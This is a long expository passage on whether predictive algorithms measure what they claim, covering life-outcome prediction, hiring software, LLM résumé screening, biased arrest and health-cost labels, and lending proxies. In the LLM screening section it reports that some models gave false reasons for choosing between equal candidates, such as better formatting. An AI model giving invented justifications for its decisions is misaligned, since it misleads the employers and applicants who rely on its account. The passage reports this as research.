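This criticism explains the result, but the advice is still hard to follow in practice. A lender cannot easily know which features are causal, and if experts reading the research literature got several wrong, its own analysts probably will too. Restricting the model to causal features makes more sense as protection against a drastic reversal, though it lowers accuracy if no reversal comes.

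The income task also shows that the advice can conflict with discrimination law, since a lender that followed the strict version would keep a person's race and drop their occupation. Nastl and Hardt classified only age, sex, race and place of birth as clearly causal. Education and occupation were only arguably causal, because income can also affect them.

Causation still matters when the decision changes the outcome, and Nastl and Hardt themselves mention pneumonia deaths outside hospital as a case where causal methods may help. But selecting only causal features would not have been enough, because asthma does affect a pneumonia patient's risk of dying and would have been kept. The researchers needed to account for the treatment.

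### Weak correlations and the limits of prediction

A model may also predict badly because its correlations, though genuine and stable, are weak. The best-known evidence comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The organizers gave researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families with a child born in a large American city around 2000. They had collected the data between the child's birth and age 9, and asked the researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15. The researchers could train their models on the age-15 outcomes for half of the families, and the organizers held back the rest for scoring.

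Submissions from 160 teams qualified. The organizers scored them by R², which is 0 for a model no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Outcome at age 15 | Best R² on held-out families |
|---|---|
| Material hardship of the household | about 0.2 |
| Child's school grades | about 0.2 |
| Child's grit (perseverance) | about 0.05 |
| Eviction | about 0.05 |
| Caregiver laid off | about 0.05 |
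| Caregiver took part in job training | about 0.05 |

A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best submissions and beat many of the others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus the outcome, or a close proxy for it, measured at age 9. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check whether a complex model beats a simple one, or a human expert, before adopting it.

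A correlation with a low R² can still be real and profitable. In the original phone-battery example, whether an applicant's phone is charged predicts repayment with an R² of less than 0.01. A lender would break even by accepting everyone but make $20 per loan by accepting only people with charged phones. If the correlation were due to chance, selecting on it would earn the lender nothing. The refused applicants have more reason to object than the lender does, since about 84 percent of them would have repaid.

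In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) checked whether the six outcomes had been unusually hard to predict. Using data from the same study, they tried to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, with up to 15,160 models for each. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, the elaborate procedure typically did little better than a very simple one. These results come from one survey and from predictions six years ahead, so they don't show how well a lender could predict next month's payment.

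*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) used interviews with 40 families to investigate why prediction was so difficult. In Nautilus' *The Unpredictability of Life*, Ian Lundberg, one of the organizers of the challenge, distinguishes two sources of error. Some errors come from events, such as a parent's death, that cannot be foreseen from earlier information. Others occur because an algorithm fails to learn a pattern that exists. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues against treating the division between reducible and irreducible error as fixed, because research keeps eliminating some of the error.

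A Dutch competition allows a rough estimate of how much prediction error is due to luck. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026), Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues describe how 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child within three years. The best survey-based model identified 66 percent of the people who did. Sivak and colleagues simulated the chance involved in conception, pregnancy and contraceptive failure, and estimated that an ideal model could have identified between 83 and 99 percent. Luck of this kind therefore explains only part of the 34 percent that the survey-based model missed.

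More data and newer methods made little difference. Some teams trained models on government records for about 4 million people, but the best of these did worse than the best survey model when Sivak and colleagues tested both on the same people. The survey model was trained on only 987 people, but the survey had asked them whether they intended to have children. Adding government records beyond the first 100,000 helped only slightly, and a fine-tuned large language model did not beat older methods based on decision trees.

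## Hiring: whether the scores predict good work

Employers who buy hiring software want to know which applicants will do good work, but much of the software isn't trained on data about work. Developers train some tools on what happened to earlier employees, such as how long they stayed or how their managers rated them. Evolv's finding about commuting distance came from such data. Other tools are trained on recruiters' past selections, so they predict which applicants a recruiter would pick. Some employers now give résumés to a general language model, such as GPT-5, which has no data on how the employer's past hires turned out.

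### How well any method predicts performance

In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) re-examined the studies that pool decades of research on how well hiring methods predict job performance. The table gives some of their average correlations. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that the higher scorer of two random applicants would be the better worker. For a correlation *r*, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, assuming that scores and performance follow a joint bell curve.

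| Method | Correlation with job performance | Chance that the higher scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 63% |
| Biographical questionnaire scored from past data | 0.38 | 62% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | 60% |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.19 | 56% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |

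These figures are adjusted upward because rejected applicants have no performance data, and a test's correlation with performance is usually weaker among the people hired than among everyone who applied. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier work had often adjusted too much. They estimate the correlation for cognitive ability tests at 0.31, compared with 0.51 in a well-known 1998 review.

The biographical questionnaire is hard to reconcile with Smith's view of data mining. To score one, researchers ask employees about their past, see which answers went with good performance, and give points for those answers, even if nobody can explain the connection. Researchers still need to check the scoring on new people, but the method predicts performance better on average than cognitive ability tests.

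In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15 percent longer than those hired without it, and hires left sooner when their managers appeared to overrule the test more often. In jobs with high turnover, staying longer is a large part of what the employer wants, though it isn't the same as working well.

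So real correlations with good work exist, and software can use them. A particular product still needs its own evidence.

### Personality scores from videos and résumés

In 2021 journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk, the Bavarian public broadcaster, tested Retorio, a Munich start-up whose software scored job applicants' personalities from short videos. The broadcaster's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) says they made several hundred clips, changing one factor at a time. An actress gave the same answers in the same manner while wearing different outfits, and video producers digitally altered recordings of a more varied group of people.

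According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, the software rated one man much more conscientious and much less neurotic with art or a bookshelf behind him than in front of a plain wall. It rated the actress less conscientious in glasses and much less neurotic in a headscarf. When the team darkened a video of a Black woman, the software rated her less agreeable and more neurotic. Changes to the sound had little effect, although the developers said that the software analysed voice as well as facial expressions and gestures. Retorio replied that such factors also count in a normal job interview. They probably do, but ordinary interviews predict performance poorly.

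The test shows that the bookshelf affected the score, but not whether people with bookshelves are more conscientious on average. Perhaps they are, in which case the shelf is like the charged phone in the lending example, a confounded correlation that is slightly informative until applicants learn to film themselves in front of books. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the study of leakage, thinks the training data probably contained no signs of job-relevant skill but many features superficially linked to personality or performance. He also writes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that the glasses raised the score, whereas Inverse reports that they lowered the actress's conscientiousness score. Either way, the software responded to something other than the behaviour it was supposed to measure.

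In *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* (2022), Rhea, Markey and colleagues tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that inferred personality from résumés or social media profiles. They checked whether each product's scores stayed stable when only something irrelevant to the job changed, not whether personality predicts success at work. Crystal frequently scored the same résumé differently as a PDF than as plain text. Humantic AI persistently linked applicants to other data about them, and the link was often wrong. Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product could count as a valid test.

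They reason that a score must be reasonably stable to be valid, but that stability doesn't guarantee validity. By the usual formula, if random noise is the only problem and two scores for the same person correlate at *R*, the noise multiplies the score's correlation with performance by √*R*. With *R* = 0.5, a score that would otherwise correlate with performance at 0.42 correlates at only 0.30. Instability alone therefore weakens a score without proving it worthless, and a correlation of 0.30 would still predict performance better than an unstructured interview.

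A bigger problem for these products is that personality predicts job performance only weakly. Suppose a video score correlates at 0.5 with applicants' answers on a conscientiousness questionnaire, which itself correlates at 0.19 with performance. If the score contains no other information about work, its correlation with performance would be about 0.5 × 0.19, or roughly 0.10. The higher scorer of two applicants would then be the better worker about 53 percent of the time.

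Retorio and Humantic AI now market themselves mainly for sales. Retorio describes its product as a coaching platform for sales teams, and the product still analyses facial expressions and tone of voice. Undated answers on Retorio's website still describe employers using it to pre-screen video applications. Humantic AI advertises "buyer intelligence" for salespeople. The new marketing doesn't show that employers have stopped using the products for hiring, or that the scores have become more stable.

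### Tools that copy past selections

Developers often train models on clicks, applications and interviews because recruitment websites have far more data on these than on how people performed once hired. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, warn that such records reflect more than suitability. Someone who did not apply for a job may have been unsuitable, but they may also have had no interest, expected to be rejected, or never seen the advertisement.

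A tool can improve these numbers without finding better workers. Zhao and Wei describe a talent-search system that raised the rate at which clicks led to further action by about 17 percent in a live experiment. They treat such results as strong evidence that a system is useful to a marketplace, but not that employers made better selections. They also do not assume that agreement with recruiters proves accuracy, since recruiters disagree with each other and may repeat old inequities.

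A model trained to copy recruiters can make better decisions than they did, because it can learn their general preference without their inconsistency. Suppose 100 strong and 100 weak applicants apply, and hurried recruiters interview 60 of the strong ones and 40 of the weak ones. A model trained on these decisions learns that applicants with the strong group's features have a 60 percent chance of an interview, and those with the weak group's features have a 40 percent chance. If the employer then selects the 100 applicants the model ranks highest, it gets all 100 strong ones.

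The same arithmetic can make discrimination worse. Suppose the 200 applicants are 100 men and 100 women, all equally good, and the recruiters interview 60 of the men and 40 of the women. If the résumés reveal sex, a model trained on those decisions and asked for the best 100 applicants will pick the 100 men, and its scores will have a real correlation with the recruiters' past selections.

Amazon's résumé tool is the usual example of this. Reuters reported in October 2018, citing five people familiar with the project, that a team at Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the system treated men and women differently for technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges, which matches Smith's example. Amazon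 edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally but could not be sure they wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and it later disbanded the team. Reuters' sources said recruiters had looked at the recommendations without relying on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

Reuters attributed the bias to the training data, ten years of résumés mostly from men, which is a plausible but incomplete explanation. If 1,000 men and 100 women apply and the company hires 10 percent of each, the word "women's" has no correlation with being hired, however few women there are. The program would learn a penalty only if women had done worse in the records, or if its design rewarded résumés for resembling the typical past one. The public account does not establish which happened, so it is an inference that Amazon's recruiters had favoured men and the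 program copied them.

According to Reuters, besides discriminating, the tool often recommended unqualified people and produced almost random results. Its programs had learned to give little weight to common programming skills and to favour verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". The gender pattern probably came from something real in the company's records, but there is much less reason to think that the tool had found any real pattern in who could do the job.

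Bo Cowgill's field experiment in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2018) had a much better result. Cowgill trained an algorithm on a company's past hiring decisions for white-collar jobs. A random half of the applicants it rated highly got an interview automatically, and human screeners decided about the others. The algorithm's choices were 14 percent more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer. Those hired were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Cowgill argues that an algorithm that learns from human decisions can correct human bias if the decisions are noisy enough, because the records then include some people whom the screeners would usually have rejected.

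Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman (2020) addressed the same lack of data in *Hiring as Exploration*. They used a large company's records on applicants for professional jobs to compare ways of choosing whom to interview. An ordinary algorithm, which picked the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired, improved on the company's hiring rate but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. A second algorithm added a bonus for applicants whose chances were more uncertain. To use invented numbers, a familiar type of applicant with a 10 percent predicted chance and a 1-point bonus would score 11, while an unfamiliar type with an 8 percent chance and a 6-point bonus would score 14. The bonus would shrink as the company interviewed more people of the unfamiliar type. This algorithm also raised the hiring rate, and it selected a more diverse group than the company's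 existing practice did.

That study measured quality mainly by whether interviewers would go on to hire the person, so it shows better prediction of a later human decision. Cowgill's productivity result is closer to what an employer wants to know, although it comes from one company.

### Language models that rank résumés

A general language model can read a job advertisement and a résumé even if the employer has not trained it. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use such models without adapting them. To test the models, the researchers needed pairs of résumés with a known right answer. They could not rely on past hiring decisions for this, because those decisions may have been wrong.

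They therefore made the pairs themselves:

1. They collected 186 job advertisements in 25 categories and had a language model list each job's required and preferred qualifications.
2. They generated a basic résumé that met exactly the required qualifications.
3. They made a stronger version by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications, and a weaker version by removing one, two or three required ones.
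4. For equally qualified pairs, they reworded the basic résumé and added signs of race and sex to each copy. Some copies had only a name associated with Black or White men or women. In others, an award or membership stated the group directly.

The models could choose either candidate or neither. Castleman and colleagues define criterion validity as the share of pairs with unequal qualifications in which the model chose the better-qualified candidate. They define discriminant validity as the share of pairs with equal qualifications in which it chose neither, since those candidates differed only in ways that should not matter. Psychologists normally use "criterion validity" more broadly, for a correlation with an outside result such as job performance.

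Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote a set of résumés for the test, in case a model favoured its own writing. The table gives the lower and higher of the two sets' results for unequal pairs. The last column covers only software engineering jobs.

| Model | Chose the better candidate: one qualification apart | Chose the better candidate: three apart | Chose neither of two equal candidates |
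|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

Most errors were refusals to choose. Averaged over all the unequal pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the worse candidate in well under 1 percent of cases, and even Llama 3.3 70B did so in only about 2 percent, but the small Llama 3.1 8B did so in about 18 percent. A refusal takes some staff time if the employer then has a person read both résumés, but a qualified applicant could miss out on the job if the employer's software drops both.

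The models did worse when the two candidates were equally qualified. Across the jobs, most models chose one candidate over the other in more than 10 percent of the pairs that carried signs of race or sex. They generally did worse when a résumé made race or sex explicit through an award or membership than when only a name suggested it. Some gave false reasons for the choice, such as better formatting when the two résumés were formatted much alike.

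Castleman and colleagues also made the models choose between equally qualified candidates. An unbiased model should select each group about half the time, but overall the models selected White men least often. They tended to prefer women to men and Black candidates to White ones. The gaps were negligible for GPT-5 but not for Claude Sonnet 4, so greater accuracy did not guarantee equal treatment. For a German-speaking sales job, the gaps were smaller or reversed. When the résumés stated race and sex directly and the models could abstain, the models wrongly favoured White men in 14 percent of comparisons, compared with an average of 24 percent for the other groups.

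These results contrast with earlier tests in which language models disadvantaged minority applicants. Castleman and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected when they trained the models to avoid that bias, but did not test this explanation. The result is hard to describe as a chance pattern in an employer's data, because the employer supplied none. It also does not look like a simple copy of past hiring.

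The models would probably be less accurate in ordinary hiring than these figures suggest. When the researchers adapted real résumés from Reddit, criterion validity fell by 9 percentage points on average, mostly because the models more often refused to choose. It also fell by 6 points when a person reworded the instructions. But the newest models in the test date from 2025, and the larger and newer ones generally did best, so current models may well make fewer of these mistakes.

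Even a perfect score would not show whether the chosen candidates do better work. The test assumes that the candidate who meets more of the advertised qualifications is the better one. Preferring that candidate is a reasonable minimum requirement for a screener, but advertised qualifications can be poor predictors of performance. In the review by Sackett and colleagues, for instance, the correlation between years of job experience and performance is below 0.1. A model that matches résumés to advertisements correctly in 99 percent of pairs may therefore be only slightly better than chance at finding the better worker, if the advertised qualifications predict performance poorly.

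### Why employers seldom find out

Narayanan argues that public pressure has led vendors to test their hiring tools for bias when they should be testing whether the scores predict good work. Many tools have passed bias audits, which compare results across groups, and vendors advertise this. As far as he knows, no vendor has allowed an independent audit of its tool's validity. A tool that scored applicants at random could easily pass a bias audit, because every group would get similar scores on average.

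Retorio's marketing fits his description. The company told employers that it had tested its models on a dataset of about 100,000 people and that the models assessed applicants regardless of skin colour, gender or age. Even if these claims were true, they would not show that high scorers did better work. New York City's audit law also focuses on differences between groups.

Narayanan's claim may not hold for the whole industry. HireVue (2021) published an audit of its assessments, covering its games for cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and personality, with separate sections on reliability, validity and fairness. An audit released by the vendor is weaker evidence than an outside test like the one by Rhea and colleagues.

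Employers could demand more, but Narayanan thinks many don't because they don't much care. Software is cheaper than interviews and can help in a legal defence, and the interviews it replaces may not have worked well either. The table of hiring methods gives this last point some support. An unstructured interview identifies the better of two random applicants about 56 percent of the time, so an employer that replaced it with a coin flip would lose only six percentage points and might never notice. Even so, Narayanan finds it demeaning to make applicants perform for a machine that may not be measuring anything relevant.

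An employer that wanted to know whether the scores predict good work could score a group of applicants, keep the scores hidden while hiring by other means, and compare the scores of those hired with their performance a year later. It would need about 190 hires for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 at the usual 5 percent significance level, and about 780 to detect a correlation of 0.1. Few employers hire that many people for one job, but a vendor with several large customers could combine their results.

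## When the recorded outcome is not the one that matters

A court that releases a defendant wants to know whether that person will commit another crime, but it usually finds out only if the police make an arrest. Developers therefore train many risk scores to predict arrests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score covers two groups of 1,000 people and that 20 percent of each group reoffend. The police arrest half of the reoffenders in group A and a quarter of those in group B.

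| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Reoffenders whom the police arrest | 100 | 50 |
| Recorded reoffending rate | 10% | 5% |
| Reoffenders among people with no new arrest | 100 of 900 (11%) | 150 of 950 (16%) |

A model calibrated to these arrests will estimate a 10 percent risk for people in group A and a 5 percent risk for those in group B. Both estimates will hold up when validated against arrests, including arrests in later years as long as policing stays the same. A court that detains everyone with an estimated risk above 8 percent will detain all of group A and release all of group B, although the two groups are equally likely to reoffend.

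The correlation between group and arrest is real, so no test for chance patterns will remove it. But it is not an unwelcome truth about who reoffends either, because the groups do not differ in that respect. If the police arrest only guilty people, then

P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(arrest | offence).

The court's data contain only the arrest rate. An arrest rate of 10 percent could mean that 20 percent reoffend and the police catch half of them, or that 40 percent reoffend and the police catch a quarter. Nobody can tell from arrests alone whether the model is wrong.

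Label bias is a systematic gap between the recorded outcome and the intended one, as in the earlier example of managers who underrated disabled employees. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) mentions a British government algorithm for finding fraudulent benefit claims. Its recorded outcome was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, so honest mistakes counted too.

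Heavier policing can distort the features as well as the outcome, because many risk scores count past arrests. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) uses a mathematical model of two groups that reoffend at the same rate. People in the heavily policed group collect more arrests and similar marks on their records, so more of those who will not reoffend are scored as high risk. Suppose 20 percent of each group will reoffend, and a score flags 60 percent of those people in both groups. If it also flags 20 percent of the people who will not reoffend in one group and 40 percent in the heavily policed group, about 43 percent of the people flagged in the first group will reoffend, compared with 27 percent in the heavily policed group.

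### Arrests for violent crime

The gap between arrests and offences is probably widest for crimes that the police have to look for. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites ample evidence that racial minorities in the United States face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. Researchers who check risk scores for racial bias have therefore often used arrests for violent offences instead.

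The criminologists Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein concluded in 2018 that violent arrests could be an almost racially unbiased measure of who commits violent crime. Fogliato and colleagues summarize the evidence for this view. The racial make-up of offenders in victims' reports roughly matches that of the people police arrest. Several studies have found that police arrest Black violent offenders at lower rates than White ones. Officers also have less discretion over arrests for violent crimes than for minor ones.

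To test the assumption, Fogliato and colleagues used FBI data on violent incidents known to the police in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each listed as Black or White.

| Offence | Incidents | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
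| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

For murder and rape, the racial difference in arrest rates was small and not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of the crime. For robbery and assault, police were more likely to arrest White offenders than Black offenders, the opposite of the bias that critics of risk scores usually fear. After adjustment, White offenders' odds of arrest were about 27 percent higher for robbery and 3 or 4 percent higher for assault. Fogliato and colleagues warn against treating these figures as the effect of race, because the results changed with the set of incidents they analysed. For example, the difference was smaller or reversed when the victim was Black.

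Much of the raw gap comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, the police made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults, compared with 54 percent in the Nashville area. Within each place, they arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51 percent of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5 percent of those with White offenders, which lowered the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the police may put less effort into solving crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less, but their data cannot show which explanation is right.

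At these rates, someone who committed four simple assaults known to the police would have about two arrests in Nashville and one in Memphis. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that evaluators have declared many re-arrest tools racially objective because two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record get the same score. A tool could pass that check and still rate the Nashville offender as riskier than the Memphis offender for the same behaviour.

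Beck and Blumstein may still be right about the average difference between races. In the FBI data, Black people made up 41 percent of the offenders but about 34 percent of those arrested, which seems to conflict with the match between arrests and victims' survey reports. But the surveys include crimes that nobody reported to the police. Fogliato and colleagues note that reporting is generally more common when the victim is Black, and most of the violence in their data was between people of the same race. Crimes by Black offenders may therefore reach the police more often and lead to arrest less often, and the two differences could roughly cancel out.

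That would not make arrests a good measure of an individual's risk. The police arrest someone for about a quarter of the rapes they know about and about 70 percent of the murders, so a score trained on arrests could seriously underestimate the risk from sex offenders. According to a national survey, victims or others reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019.

### Health costs and health needs

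Nobody has a complete record of offences that could be used to correct arrest data. In medicine, however, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) was able to compare a recorded outcome with something much closer to the intended one. It studied a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, including attention from dedicated nurses. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the manufacturer had trained the score to predict medical costs. The score did not use race.

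The researchers obtained the scores, costs and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The score looked fair when judged by costs. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, for example, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that qualified patients for the program automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Tests for diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia also showed that Black patients were in worse health.

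The score underestimated Black patients' needs because their care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, child care and distrust of doctors.

To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A real score could not match this result, because the simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded after the score was due. The researchers therefore trained three new models on the same kinds of features, again without race, and changed only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes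 the 3 percent of patients each model rated highest.

| Outcome used for training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training on illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model trained on illness also identified more of the illness but less of the cost. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried an outcome that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

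Doctors could consider patients who scored below the automatic cut-off, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent under random selection among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9 percent.

The manufacturer had some reason for its choice, since the program was partly meant to save money and sick patients tend to cost more. A health system that wanted only to find expensive patients could have used the score without this problem. But Obermeyer and colleagues say that such programs do not reduce costs overall and mainly prevent sudden, serious declines in health.

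Illness counts are also imperfect, because an illness appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that poor care and barriers to access lead to underdiagnosis. If Black patients in this hospital had more undiagnosed illnesses, the true gap was larger than the study found.

Gathering better outcome data for every patient can be expensive, but a small sample may be enough to choose among the available outcomes. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that used 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data, to detect the problem with using costs as the outcome and identify a less biased one.

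### Why more information can make a score worse

A developer who cannot change the recorded outcome and adds features to compensate may make predictions of the intended outcome worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that this can happen even when the added feature improves predictions of the recorded outcome. Nastl and Hardt's experiments seem to support adding features, since their most accurate models used every feature, but the experiments measured accuracy against recorded outcomes.

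Suppose two people have two past arrests each. One lives in a heavily policed area, where half of all offences lead to arrest, and the other lives where a quarter do. Suppose also that in both areas, people with a record have committed four offences on average, and that a person's future offending usually falls halfway between their past level and that average.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
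|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Likely past offences | 4 | 8 |
| Expected future offences | 4 | 6 |
| Expected future arrests | 2 | 1.5 |

A model that uses only past arrests gives the same score to two people with the same arrest record, even if one lives in a more heavily policed area. Adding neighbourhood makes the model predict arrests more accurately, but it will then give the higher score to the person in the heavily policed area, who is likely to commit fewer offences.

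The example assumes that the police arrest people at different rates for the same behaviour. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of Seattle in which concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same.

Their theorem compares people who are alike in all the features the model already uses. Adding another feature changes the model's mean squared error, measured against the intended outcome, by

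*V* − 2*C*.

Here *V* is the average variance that the new feature creates among the predictions for such people, and *C* is the average covariance between those predictions and the intended outcome. The new feature spreads out scores that would otherwise have been equal, which increases the error unless the higher scores go to people with a sufficiently higher risk of the intended outcome. In the example, the higher score goes to the person with the lower risk, so *C* is negative and the error must rise.

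The developer should therefore leave out a feature with a linear effect on the prediction if, among otherwise similar people, it correlates with the recorded and intended outcomes in opposite directions. If the recorded outcome differs from the intended one only by noise unrelated to the features, adding information generally helps, as developers usually assume.

The rule is hard to apply because the developer can calculate only the correlation with the recorded outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. They had real data on new arrests but simulated offending. The simpler model did better when they assumed that people from heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others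 of the same age and with the same number of arrests. The other model did better when they assumed that these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The county cannot learn from this exercise which assumption is true.

In the health-cost case, researchers could compare two models directly, using an artificial version of the hospital data released to protect patients' privacy. Both models predicted future costs. The first used 150 features, including past costs and demographic information, and the second used only the 128 features describing current health. The second model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, whatever the size of the program, and it also selected more Black patients.

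Smith's complaint about searching for patterns without a theory is stronger here than for chance correlations, which new data can expose. When the recorded outcome is biased, a developer needs some explanation of how the record was made to decide which features to use.

### Testing whether a score measures something else

Coston proposes a test that does not require data on the intended outcome. It concerns discriminant validity, which here means that a score predicts what it is supposed to predict better than it predicts something it should not be measuring. The test has four steps:

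1. Choose one or more acceptable outcomes, such as grades, and an unacceptable one, such as race.
2. Use some of the data to recalibrate the score separately for each outcome, so that it gives a probability of high grades, a probability of being White, and so on.
3. For each remaining person, measure how far each probability was from the truth.
4. Test whether the errors are larger for the unacceptable outcome than for the acceptable ones.

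If they are significantly larger, the score passes. Some correlation with race is not a failure by itself. Failing is also inconclusive, since the sample may be too small to show a difference.

Coston first tried the test on a model that used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students would get above-median grades in their first year. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall law school grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but failed for race. For 91 percent of students, it predicted race better than it predicted any of the three acceptable outcomes. A second model, designed to conceal race, failed too.

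Recalibration does not seem to remove the effect of different base rates entirely, although Coston argues that it keeps them from affecting the comparison. In this dataset, 93 percent of students were White. After recalibration, a random score would give every student a 93 percent chance of being White, which is close to the truth for 93 percent of them, but only about a 50 percent chance of above-median grades. It would probably fail the test even though it contained no information about race.

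The first model's result is probably justified. On a metric that does not depend on base rates, where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.89 for separating White from non-White students and 0.63 to 0.76 for the three measures of success. The failure of the model designed to conceal race is much weaker evidence.

Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The acceptable outcome was a new arrest within two years, and the unacceptable ones were being under 25 and being Black. COMPAS did not pass for either. The result for age was not close to passing, but under a third of the defendants were under 25, so the base rate may again have affected it. The p-value for race was 0.0255, just above the 0.025 threshold Coston used to allow for testing two outcomes. COMPAS scored 0.70 for arrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race on the measure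 that ignores base rates.

Even if COMPAS had clearly passed the test, that would not have shown that it predicts offending, as Coston acknowledges. The model in the opening example would fail because its score depends only on the group. If its developer added age and past arrests, the model might predict arrests better than it predicted group membership. It might then pass and still overstate the risk of group A relative to group B.

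Comparing a score with a second record of the same problem can give more direct evidence. Coston and colleagues describe such a check of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. Children with high scores were more likely to need hospital treatment for an injury later. This suggests that the score reflects danger to the child as well as the habits of the officials who decide on removals. The second record must not share the faults of the first. Checking a score that predicts arrests against convictions would help much less, because a conviction normally requires an arrest.

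## Lending: real predictors that also track race or sex

A missed payment is much closer to what a lender cares about than an arrest is to what a court cares about, so biased outcome data is a smaller problem in credit than in criminal justice. The main dispute in lending is about features that predict default but also differ between racial groups or between men and women.

US lenders may not base credit decisions on race or sex, so they leave both out of their models. The remaining features can still reveal an applicant's race or sex. Suppose 20 percent of applicants belong to a minority group, and one zip code, one employer and one bank are each three times as common among them as among other applicants. Someone with one of these features has a 43 percent chance of belonging to the group. If the features are otherwise unrelated, someone with all three has an 87 percent chance, and deleting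 one of the three only lowers it to 69 percent.

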